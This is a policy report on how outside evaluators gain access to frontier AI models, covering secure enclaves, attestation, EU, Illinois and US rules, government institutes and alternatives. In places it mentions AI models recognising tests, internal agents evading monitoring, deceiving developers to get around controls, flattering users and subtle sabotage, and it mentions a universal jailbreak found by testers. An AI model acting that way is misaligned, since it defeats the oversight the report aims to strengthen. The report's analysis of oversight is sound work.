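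The protection was also incomplete. Some of Google's code was too hard to replace with open-source versions, so AVERI knowingly accepted that not all of it could be inspected or checked against the approved list. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. The system is meant to protect users from an untrustworthy cloud company, but here the cloud company also owned the model under test. Another organisation could verify the attestation in future, which would remove part of this problem.

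Trask and colleagues estimated the extra computing overhead at below 5%, based on earlier measurements by Nvidia. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report. The public learned that the method could work, but neither AVERI nor Google published a safety score for Gemini.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

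A company could submit a cautious model for testing and sell a different one. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a way to catch this. The evaluator tests the model in an enclave, which signs the result together with proof of what it ran. The result goes into a public registry, and users can later check that the model answering them is the one that passed. The prototype produced the expected benchmark results at 2.2 times the cost of an ordinary CPU, and CPUs are already much slower than GPUs for large models.

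*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a way to build similar checks into AI hardware. The hardware could also prove that a developer ran certain tests at regular intervals during training. This is still a proposal.

Such a proof applies only to what the fingerprint covers. If the fingerprint covers the weights alone, the company can still change the model's instructions, tools or safety filters without breaking the match. If it covers the whole system, every small update breaks the match, and somebody has to decide whether the company must repeat the test.

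### Which questions each method can answer

| Question | Suitable method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model respond safely to prompts it has never seen? | An enclave like AVERI's | It tests only the prompts the evaluator thought of |
| Is the model behaving well because it recognises a test? | White-box work on site, or an enclave with an inspection interface | An enclave that returns only answers cannot show what the model recognised |
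| Do staff act on warnings about internal agents? | On-site work with interviews and records | Other researchers cannot repeat it |
| Is the model in use the one that passed? | Attestation of the live service | It shows that the model is the same, not that the test was good |

Enclaves work best for questions that both sides can write down as a program in advance. If an odd result suggests a new test, the developer may have to approve more code, which gives it time to object and reveals something about what the evaluator has found. An evaluator working on site can run the new test the same afternoon if their permissions allow it.

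*auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes a tool that could help evaluators check company records. An openly available language model runs in an enclave and carries out agreed commands on private data. It might search a year of monitoring logs for ignored alerts without anyone reading the rest. But it could not verify that the company had supplied all the logs, and it might misread some of them.

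### When secrecy is an excuse

Developers have good reasons for secrecy, as Brundage and colleagues accept. A company cannot recall stolen weights, and the theft of a dangerous model would harm the public as well as the company. Even so, RUSI recommends that security concerns not impede evaluations critical to safety.

A security objection is most convincing when the developer names the threat and says which protection would be enough. For example, the risk that activations could reveal a model's weights is a good reason to limit how many activations an evaluator can take off-site. If the evaluator accepts a strict limit and the developer still refuses access, the developer needs a better reason.

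Anthropic has thousands of staff, so six vetted people from METR on company computers probably add little to the risk of theft. But METR also works inside OpenAI, so its people could carry an idea from one competitor to the other, which is a risk most employees don't pose. Separate teams and cooling-off periods would reduce that risk without keeping METR out of either company.

Keeping results secret needs a separate justification from keeping weights and prompts secret. The enclave in AVERI's pilot protected the weights and prompts, and an overall score could have been published without exposing either. Withholding the score may have been scientifically justified, because the test was small and mainly meant to try out the method. That justification would not apply to a full safety evaluation of a leading model.

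Security should also become a weaker excuse for refusing access as the tools improve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use. Developers can help close it by paying for engineers to adapt their code and lawyers to prepare standard agreements. A company that does neither but still cites security when it turns evaluators away has chosen to leave the problem unsolved.

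## What do governments require, and can public bodies do the checking?

Frontier developers can usually refuse access to outside evaluators without breaking the law. The European Union has done the most to change that. Since August 2026, its officials have been able to demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. Illinois will require audits by private firms from 2028. California requires developers to report to the state on some of their own risks, and the US federal government relies on voluntary pledges.

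| Rule | Who chooses the evaluator? | What access? | Who sees the result? | What follows a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (optional) | The developer | "Appropriate" access, which the code does not define | The European Commission | No automatic penalty, but the Commission can investigate |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission | Whatever the Commission specifies | The Commission, with no duty under Article 92 to publish | Possible fines and, in urgent cases, a block on sales |
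| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | All materials the audit reasonably needs | The public and state officials, with redactions | Fines if the developer broke the law |
| California SB 53 | Nobody, as it requires no evaluator | None | State officials, who receive the developer's own summaries | Fines if the developer broke the law |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | The developer | Whatever the developer and auditor agree | A committee of the developer's board | The committee should make sure the company fixes the problem |

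### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models. Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) or in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The code's safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones.

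Companies that sign the code agree to let qualified independent evaluators assess these models. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the relevant appendices, including two exceptions. A company does not need an outside evaluator if it has shown that the model is comparably safe to an earlier one, or if it made reasonable efforts to find an evaluator and failed.

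Both exceptions are understandable, since testing every minor update would waste scarce evaluators' time. But the company first judges whether its new model is comparably safe, and an outside evaluator might disagree. The other exception weakens the duty when evaluators are in short supply, as they are now.

The code is also vague about access. Charnock and colleagues point out that it calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. Its examples include activations, gradients, chains of thought and versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, so its drafters clearly had more than black-box testing in mind. But a company could still argue that a week of black-box testing was appropriate for a particular model, and an evaluator who wanted activations would have no definition to cite in response. The three access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose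 would provide a definition, but companies don't have to use them.

### The European Commission's own evaluations

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can have its AI Office or independent experts evaluate a model, rather than rely on evaluators that companies choose. The evaluation may check whether a company is obeying the Act, if the information the company supplied is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

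*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask an AI company for a model's weights and source code, access to the computers that host it, and the means to inspect and change the system while it runs. The Commission can request every level of access that the company's employees have, and levels beyond those. The company must also make sure that technical constraints don't seriously hinder the evaluation.

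A company can learn from its security logs what evaluators are looking for. The regulation therefore lets the Commission require the company to switch off logging of the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Evaluators working under voluntary agreements are unlikely to get this protection.

When the Commission appoints experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the past 12 months. These ties do not automatically disqualify an expert. This flexibility is probably useful, because the evaluators who know frontier models best, such as METR and Apollo Research, have agreements with the companies. A company can object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the appointment.

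If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine the company after giving it at least 21 days to respond. In urgent cases it can act sooner and keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious harm and initial evidence that the company broke the Act.

These are by far the strongest powers in the table, but the Commission could only start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026, so it has had little time to show how it will use them. Article 92 also provides for investigations rather than routine inspection. Officials need a specific reason to open an evaluation, so they will not be on site when an internal agent first evades its monitoring. The public may learn little, since the Commission must protect business secrets.

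### What Illinois requires

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), these companies must commission an audit every year, beginning 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

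The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The details below come from the engrossed bill, which predates the signed law, so some may have changed.

Each large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident. The framework must cover internal use as well as public release. The auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, and assesses its internal controls.

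The Illinois bill gives the auditor a right to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. METR could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report only because Anthropic agreed. An Illinois auditor could insist on seeing the private version of any document the bill requires. The comparison could have legal consequences, because the bill also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

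The company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety, but it must describe each kind of redaction and justify it as far as it safely can. The state's attorney general is the only official who can enforce the law, yet the bill gives the attorney general a right only to the redacted version.

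The bill's rules on independence are weaker than they look, because the developer still picks and pays its own auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the reform. The bill lacks even Gujarat's rules on certificates and rotation. It does bar either party from having a financial interest in the other, so Anthropic could not hire Goodfire, in which it has invested, but OpenAI could. Payment can't depend on the findings, and the auditor must disclose its methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must also sign the report.

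A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic spent about $1 million on computing and infrastructure every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The fine would hardly deter such a company, though a public report that it had broken its safety promises might worry its customers and investors. The bill doesn't let the auditor or the state stop a release because of bad audit results.

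The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. Private citizens can't sue under it, so an attorney general who lost interest could leave the penalties unused.

### Internal use and whistleblowers

Neither California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, nor New York's frontier AI law requires an outside audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California does require large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Illinois's law copies this rule and exempts the summaries from freedom-of-information requests.

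Officials now hear about a subject that companies could previously keep private. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary, and the state gets no outside opinion on either. If a company underestimates how often its agents evade monitoring, the summary will contain the same mistake.

Employees could correct some of these mistakes. Both states protect whistleblowers, and Wilson Sonsini reports that covered employees in California can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees. The Illinois bill protects safety staff who take certain concerns to state or federal authorities, or to the right people inside the company. It doesn't list outside evaluators, or even the company's legally required auditor, among those recipients. This gap is significant after the dismissals at OpenAI, because an engineer who told the auditor about a suppressed safety warning might have to rely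 on other laws for protection.

Illinois also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, but defines them narrowly. Most categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have qualified only if the model had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and the deception had shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

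### The White House Accord

The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk of xAI and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The two-page document describes four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
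2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

At first it had no deadlines either. On 3 December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. According to the White House, they "will aim" to hold the board committee's first review by the same date (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor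 model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Companies are supposed to hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors will check. An auditor might use that month to help write better standards, but it would then be checking its own work. Companies could avoid this by having the AI Evaluator Forum or a government body comment on the standards instead.

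The accord could still have some effect because it covers six companies, including some that have never allowed embedded evaluators, and because a company that missed a deadline set with the White House would attract attention. But a company can meet the commitment to hire an auditor by signing a narrow contract for a confidential report that goes only to a committee of its own board.

### The British and American institutes

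Two public bodies already test frontier models: UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Neither relies on a legal power to demand access to a model. Companies give them access voluntarily and have no obligation to act on what the testers find, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) explains.

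UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 shows how good government testing can be and where its power ends. The institute found the model was the most capable in the world on individual hacking tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI still planned to release it to the public, with safeguards to block dangerous requests from ordinary users.

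UK AISI therefore tested the safeguards too. After six hours of expert work, it found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks. OpenAI released the model even though UK AISI could not properly test that final version and so could not confirm that the fix worked.

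The test did some good, because OpenAI learned of a serious weakness and the public learned that UK AISI had not verified the repair. GPT-5.5 may well have been safe to release. But the institute had no right to test the final version and no way to delay the release until it had done so, and more staff could not have given it either power.

CAISI's problems go back to its beginnings. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI safety work in 2023, writes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) that the government should have placed evaluation teams inside and alongside the leading companies, but that its small team "had neither the funding nor the access to do it". Taylor says this was still true in August 2026. Taylor has a commercial interest in verification, as the head of a company that develops AI with checkable results, but is also admitting a failure in work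 that Taylor led.

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Depends on companies' consent, and they can ignore its findings | The same |
| Staff | Strong technical expertise, including people who can break a leading company's safeguards | Began as a small, underfunded team; can draw on other agencies |
| Access | Tests models before release, but could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards | Tests models before release, but Taylor says it still lacks teams inside companies |
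| Publication | Published its GPT-5.5 findings, including the jailbreak | Has a classified testing process; Taylor wants public tests alongside it |

Companies also decide which governments get access. Transformer reports that Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to American organisations and UK AISI, and that central banks and intelligence agencies elsewhere worried about being disadvantaged. Even the US government's cybersecurity agency reportedly lacked access. Anthropic had good reasons to restrict a model so good at hacking, but a private company was in effect deciding which public authorities could prepare for it.

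The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 asks companies to submit models for review 30 days before release, but does not require it. An early draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

### Could public bodies do the work themselves?

The GPT-5.5 test suggests that a government can hire people who are good enough. On some subjects, public bodies may be better placed than any private evaluator. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a US task force, set up in November 2024, that combines expertise from several agencies to test AI for national security risks. The Department of Energy also tests models with help from its national laboratories. People who know which details of a weapon are secret can judge whether a model has revealed one, but a nonprofit usually can't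 employ such people to do this.

Ho and colleagues consider independence and resources the main obstacles to good evaluation. Their article is mostly about AI that the government uses, but both problems arise with frontier models too. A public institute has to compete with rich companies for the same specialists, and its budget depends on politicians who may change their minds. In 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make developers of certain high-risk models share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

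Government evaluators aren't paid by AI companies, but they answer to ministers or a president. Transformer describes reports that the Commerce Department had lined up Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, then changed its mind while Burns was joining. At about the same time, the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk while another security agency was reportedly using Anthropic's best model. A government with so many interests in a company might want its evaluators to be unusually harsh or lenient. The director of a public institute would need a fixed term and the right to publish so that the public doesn't have to rely on the government's word.

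Governments also have some power as customers. US agencies must test the AI they use in high-stakes settings, and Ho and colleagues explain that the agencies' contracts must not prevent this. Private customers have to negotiate for the right to test. One elite law school found that its licence for a new AI product would have forbidden any "test or review", and got the clause removed only at the last minute. Taylor suggests that agencies buy only systems that come with evidence from public tests. This could influence companies quickly, without a new law, but it would reveal little about models that a company uses only internally and does not sell.

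### Four ways to organise the checking

One argument for voluntary access is that it already exists. Anthropic and OpenAI admitted evaluators within months of their pledges, while audits in Illinois will not start until 2028. The terms can also improve as companies and evaluators learn. But a company can refuse the evaluator it fears most, and the public will usually not hear about it.

AVERI, Brundage's institute, prefers mandatory audits and endorsed the Illinois bill. MINT Research reports that Brundage has suggested either a pooled industry fund to pay for audits or a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select" their auditors. Illinois adopted neither idea, but it could add the second with a simple amendment that has the state keep a list of qualified auditors and assign one to each company.

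A list like that would be a mild form of licensing. Under full licensing, a government agency would decide who may audit frontier developers and could withdraw permission from auditors that did careless work. This would make it harder for a developer to hire a friendly but incompetent auditor. It would also give the agency power to exclude critics, and strict entry rules could shut out new auditors when there are already too few.

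Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill on 16 October 2026, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's article *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. To block a model, the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

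A court hearing protects companies from arbitrary bans, which matters when the government has other disputes with them. But it is hard to prove that a catastrophe is imminent, especially if the company holds the best evidence. The European Commission, by contrast, can block a model on initial evidence of a breach and finish its investigation later. A broad federal override of state law could matter just as much, because it could remove a condition in the Illinois bill. The bill lets companies follow a federal law instead of the state's incident-reporting rules only if the federal law also requires independent audits that are at least roughly as strict.

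Resident state examiners would be the most demanding option. They would work inside the company, as embedded evaluators do, but the government would employ them and the company could not remove them. Taylor wants Congress to fund embedded public teams, though mainly to measure models during development, not to police the company. Taylor opposes a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a standards body funded by AI companies, because it would put the testing "inside the institutions being measured".

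Bank examination suggests that resident examiners with legal powers can restrain risky behaviour. AI examiners would not have to be permanent civil servants, which might ease the shortage of staff. The European Commission's rules already let officials appoint outside experts and send them in under the Commission's legal power to demand access. Under such an appointment, METR's staff could do much the same work as they do at Anthropic now, but Anthropic could not end it. Of the four options, combining public authority with private expertise in this way looks the most promising, provided that the government publishes the experts' findings.

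### The case against mandates

Legally required audits can easily become a formality. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that auditors under the Illinois law check whether companies comply "with their own standards". If one company promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons and another promises to test "where appropriate", the second can skip the tests and still pass its audit. The law therefore gives every company a reason to promise less. The ban on misleading statements and the duty to explain changes to the framework limit this, but neither sets a minimum level of safety.

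Critics can also doubt that there are enough auditors, because few organisations can assess frontier models now. Illinois accepts firms that have hired or contracted experts in frontier AI safety, so a large consulting firm could qualify by bringing in a few specialists. That would increase the supply, but many of the new auditors would know more about compliance than about AI. Still, few firms will train AI auditors until somebody has to pay for them, and the 2028 start date gives firms more than a year to prepare.

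The cost to developers is a weaker objection, because the most basic audit that Brundage and colleagues describe would cost the smallest company that Illinois covers about 0.1% of its annual revenue.

Immature standards are the most serious problem. The Illinois bill requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but there is no agreed way yet to audit the safety of a frontier model. If a law wrote today's methods into detailed rules, companies might still be running the same tests after models had learned to recognise them. To avoid this, the EU's code calls for companies to use at least the state of the art, which can change without a new law. That flexibility also leads to more argument about what the code requires.

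A mandate can start with questions that auditors can already answer clearly, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether its monitoring covered all its internal agents and whether anybody overruled a safety warning. To answer these, auditors need access and legal protection more than new science. Requiring them to certify that a model is safe would be premature, since even METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the unpublished evidence they both examined.

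## What could be done instead of privileged access, or alongside it?

Governments and companies could widen access for researchers in general instead of admitting a few chosen evaluators. They could also rely on people inside the industry, such as rival developers or a company's own auditors.

| Alternative | Barrier it lowers | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public computing for universities | Cost of hardware | Everything the developer keeps secret |
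| Companies' research access programmes | Cost of using commercial models | Unreleased models, training data, safety filters |
| Safe harbours | Fear of bans and lawsuits | The same as before |
| Legal right of access for vetted researchers | The company's power to refuse | Whatever the law exempts, such as some trade secrets |
| Study of open-weight models | Need for the developer's permission | Closed models and how companies use them |
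| Tests by rival developers | Lack of money and skilled staff | Anything a company won't show a competitor |
| Internal audit | Secrecy, but only within the company | Nearly everything, as far as the public is concerned |

### Public computing

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers free use of computers, data and AI models supplied by public bodies and companies. It began as a pilot in January 2024. GovExec (2026) reports that it was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming permanent. By September, the National Science Foundation counted more than 800 research projects.

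Some NAIRR projects bear directly on AI safety. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that studied whether attackers could get AI coding assistants to insert malicious code into programs that look normal. NAIRR also supports the National Deep Inference Fabric, which will let researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. Other projects deal with farm pests and cancer treatment, so safety researchers have to compete with them for time on the same machines.

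NAIRR started small by industry standards. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot Estimating Compute* estimated that its first machines were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s in April 2024. One supercomputer, Summit, supplied 87.5% of that and was due to close in October. AI projects received about 3.2 × 10^24 calculations in total, roughly a thirtieth of the 10^26 that Illinois uses to define one frontier model. NAIRR has added other machines since. But the $35 million that NSF awarded in 2026 for a five-year operations centre (Mann Bruch, 2026) excludes hardware and direct research, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

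Britain's counterpart is the AI Research Resource. According to DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, it had about 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol and 1,024 Intel chips in Cambridge in April 2026, the same as at its launch in July 2025. Even if every chip matched an H100, OpenAI would still have had about 270 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* page now lists a different Cambridge machine, Zenith.

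The British government has committed over £1 billion to make the resource at least 20 times larger by 2030, according to DSIT (2026). It would have the computing power of roughly 130,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 at the end of 2023, so British researchers would share slightly more in 2030 than OpenAI had to itself about six years earlier. These comparisons are rough because Epoch AI has to infer much of a developer's computing power from its electricity use and spending.

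The gap doesn't matter for many studies. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports on an official evaluation that found 414 projects at 43 universities. If all of them had run at once, with equal shares and no other users, each would have had about 15 chips, compared with a median of four used in published papers on foundation models. The evaluation found that capacity had met demand so far, although new allocations to start-ups were beginning to strain it.

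Public computing can support a great deal of testing, and a larger resource could support experiments on how training produces particular behaviour. But public computing can't support a repeat of a frontier training run, and no amount of computing would let a university find out what permissions OpenAI gives its internal agents.

### Companies' research access programmes

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) reviewed the terms that six developers offered outside researchers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection subsidised access to their models. Applicants had to describe themselves and their projects. Anthropic reviewed applications about every four weeks and OpenAI every four to six, but it was somewhat unclear how they chose among applicants.

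The subsidies helped researchers pay for systematic tests, which may send a model thousands of questions, but did not let them examine the model much more closely. Researchers often could not examine the filters around a model or use versions without safety training. The leading developers withheld their training data for legal, reputational and competitive reasons. None of the six developers shared information about how people used its models, even though developers were logging prompts to catch abuse.

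Hidden changes to a product can also spoil an experiment. OpenAI's and Google's image generators at one time added words to users' requests so that pictures of people would be more diverse. A researcher who didn't know this could easily have mistaken the effect of the added words for a tendency of the model.

Harrington and Vermeulen's main concern was that developers decide who gets access, and can favour projects that suit their own priorities or threaten them less. A public intermediary partly solves this. According to UCR Research Computing's *KB008*, a university guide from February 2026, American researchers can apply through NAIRR for credits to use OpenAI and Anthropic models. But donors can still attach conditions. OpenAI's original donation of $1.25 million in credits was for work on safety, evaluation and social effects, while Anthropic's credits were not for research on model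 safety.

Since the 2024 review, a few outsiders, such as the Max Planck team that tested Mythos Preview, have gained much deeper access. They got it mostly through individual arrangements, which don't entitle other academics to the same access.

Companies can offer good testing terms to large numbers of people. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI let the public attack their models through special connections that allowed many queries and did not ban anyone for forbidden prompts. Participants worked on secure laptops and had a procedure for reporting flaws. This was black-box testing at a single event, but a permanent programme could use much the same rules.

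### Safe harbours and flaw reports

A safety researcher and a criminal may send a model the same prompts, so the company's monitoring software can hardly tell them apart. Harrington and Vermeulen cite a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, which found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Enforcement seemed fairly rare. In one case, Midjourney closed several paid accounts without a refund while their owners were testing whether its image generator copied protected works.

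Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour that would protect researchers from both lawsuits and account bans. Protection from bans matters just as much in practice, because a researcher who is banned can't finish the study.

The legal risk in the United States is probably smaller than many researchers fear. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that someone with legitimate access to a database does not violate the main anti-hacking law by using that access for an improper purpose. A year later the Justice Department said it would not prosecute good-faith security research. By the same reasoning as the Court's, asking a model forbidden questions from an ordinary account looks more like a breach of contract than hacking. But no clear rule covered AI safety testing when Harrington and Vermeulen wrote, and the department's policy doesn't stop a company from suing.

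As of August 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cohere paid outsiders for reporting security flaws, but only OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly promised a safe harbour for good-faith security research. It was unclear whether any of the six companies protected people who reported safety flaws, which may not count as security flaws. For example, a model that helps plan a terrorist attack may be working exactly as its software allows, unlike one with a bug that exposes another customer's messages.

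In 2025 Longpre and a larger group proposed a shared system for reporting flaws in AI. Researchers would use a standard form, developers would accept reports about all kinds of flaws, and a coordinating body would pass each report to everyone it might concern. The coordinating body would help because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. Without it, a researcher may have to contact half a dozen companies and negotiate with each over when to publish.

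Criminals may call themselves researchers to claim a safe harbour, so a company could protect only people who follow set rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw privately before publishing it. Harrington and Vermeulen also recommend fast appeals for researchers who lose their accounts. Safe harbours cost little and take nothing away from evaluators with deeper access, so companies have few good reasons to refuse them. However, they only make existing access safer to use.

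### A legal right for vetted researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act can make a reluctant company open its records. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, decides which researchers qualify:

1. The researcher applies to the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base, or to the coordinator at home, who makes a first assessment and forwards it.
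2. The coordinator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses the funding, can keep the data secure and will publish the results free of charge. The applicant must also need the data to study systemic risks in the EU or measures against them.
3. The coordinator sends the platform a reasoned request.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may do so only if it lacks the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets, and it must propose an alternative.
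5. The coordinator rules on any objection, and the platform provides access.

A researcher who wants data through a company's own programme has to persuade the company, whereas under Article 40 the company has to persuade a regulator that the researcher should not get the data.

This right took a long time to become usable. The EU adopted the Act in 2022, but the detailed rules for vetted access took effect only in October 2025. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, which investigate automated systems, had already tested the law in early 2024 by asking Microsoft for data, including data on public use of its Copilot assistant. Enforcement has begun with a simpler duty in the same article, to give researchers access to data that is already public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for failing to do so. The fine shows that the Commission will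 punish obstruction, but it does not show how well vetted access works when a company cites trade secrets.

Harrington and Vermeulen argue that Article 40 could already apply to models that Microsoft, Google and Meta build into very large platforms. The approach would suit data about chatbot use particularly well, because it resembles the platform data the law was written for. Researchers could study, for example, how often a chatbot encourages users who describe dangerous plans.

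Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives vetted researchers access to platform data, would work less well for AI models themselves. A platform can copy a year of posts into a secure database, but a researcher who wants a model's activations needs the company's machines and probably its engineers. The company would also have a stronger trade-secret objection, and it may replace the model before vetting is finished. Article 40 would not cover a model that a company uses only internally, because that model has no public users.

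A law written for AI could avoid some of these problems by starting with usage statistics, incident records and older checkpoints, and by keeping the most sensitive material in secure enclaves. It would also need to define "researcher" sensibly. EU law defines researchers by their affiliation with a research organisation, and Harrington and Vermeulen warn that this may exclude people at groups that also do advocacy. The Commission can already demand deep access for experts it appoints to investigate a model, but this does not help a professor who wants to study a different question.

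### Open-weight models

Researchers who study open-weight models need nobody's approval, and others can repeat their work. They also have as much time as they like, which no evaluator of an unreleased closed model has had.

In October 2026 Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks. It scored about as well as the best closed models had in March or April. Researchers need hardware to study models of this size. An earlier model, GLM-5.1, ran on eight GPUs in Pour Demain's enclave prototype, twice as many as the typical academic AI researcher could use in 2024. Open weights therefore help researchers most when they also have access to public computing.

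When training data is open, outsiders can also check it for harmful or illegal content. Researchers who examined LAION-5B, an open dataset used to train some image generators, found racist content and child sexual abuse material. Outsiders could not have checked a closed developer's data this way, and the legal trouble such findings bring gives developers another reason to keep their data closed.

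That lag matters little for most research on how language models work, but it matters a great deal when capabilities jump, as they did with Mythos Preview. The supply of strong open-weight models also depends on whether companies keep publishing them. Even with no lag, researchers could not learn how OpenAI monitors its agents by studying an open-weight model.

### Tests by rival developers

In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude 4 Opus and Sonnet. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards for the tests, which deliberately put the models in difficult situations.

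The tests found problems in both companies' models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs and bioweapons and for planning terrorist attacks. The Claude models refused more often, but were better at subtle sabotage in a test called SHADE-Arena. OpenAI's o3 appeared better aligned than Claude 4 Opus. Models from both companies sometimes flattered simulated users and endorsed their harmful decisions.

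AI companies could test each other's models. Rivals have the expertise, staff and computing power that universities lack. They may also think of different tests, and Anthropic pointed out that there are too many ways to design test scenarios for one team to explore them all. A competitor has little reason to hide bad news unless it expects the same favour in return. If two companies know that they will test each other again next year, each has an incentive to be lenient, and a third company outside the arrangement would have no say.

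The larger problem is access, since a developer is less likely to show its training methods to a rival than to anyone else. These tests covered only public models and did not include GPT-5. OpenAI tested Claude through the same interface that paying customers use. With the same relaxed safeguards, a well-funded university could have done much of the work. Cross-testing is useful for getting second opinions about finished models, but it would be a poor way to investigate internal use.

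### Internal audit

A company's internal auditors can in principle see any internal information they need. They examine how the company manages its risks, and report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they check. Most large listed companies and banks already have them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers how internal audit might work at a frontier developer.

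Audits could be divided into three levels. At the model level, auditors would check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how the model behaves. This gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay releases and goes out of date fastest. At the system level, they would check whether monitoring and access controls work in daily operation, and auditors with ordinary IT experience could do much of this. At the governance level, they would check whether the board hears about serious risks and whether anyone can override a safety decision. Findings at this level last longer because governance arrangements change slowly.

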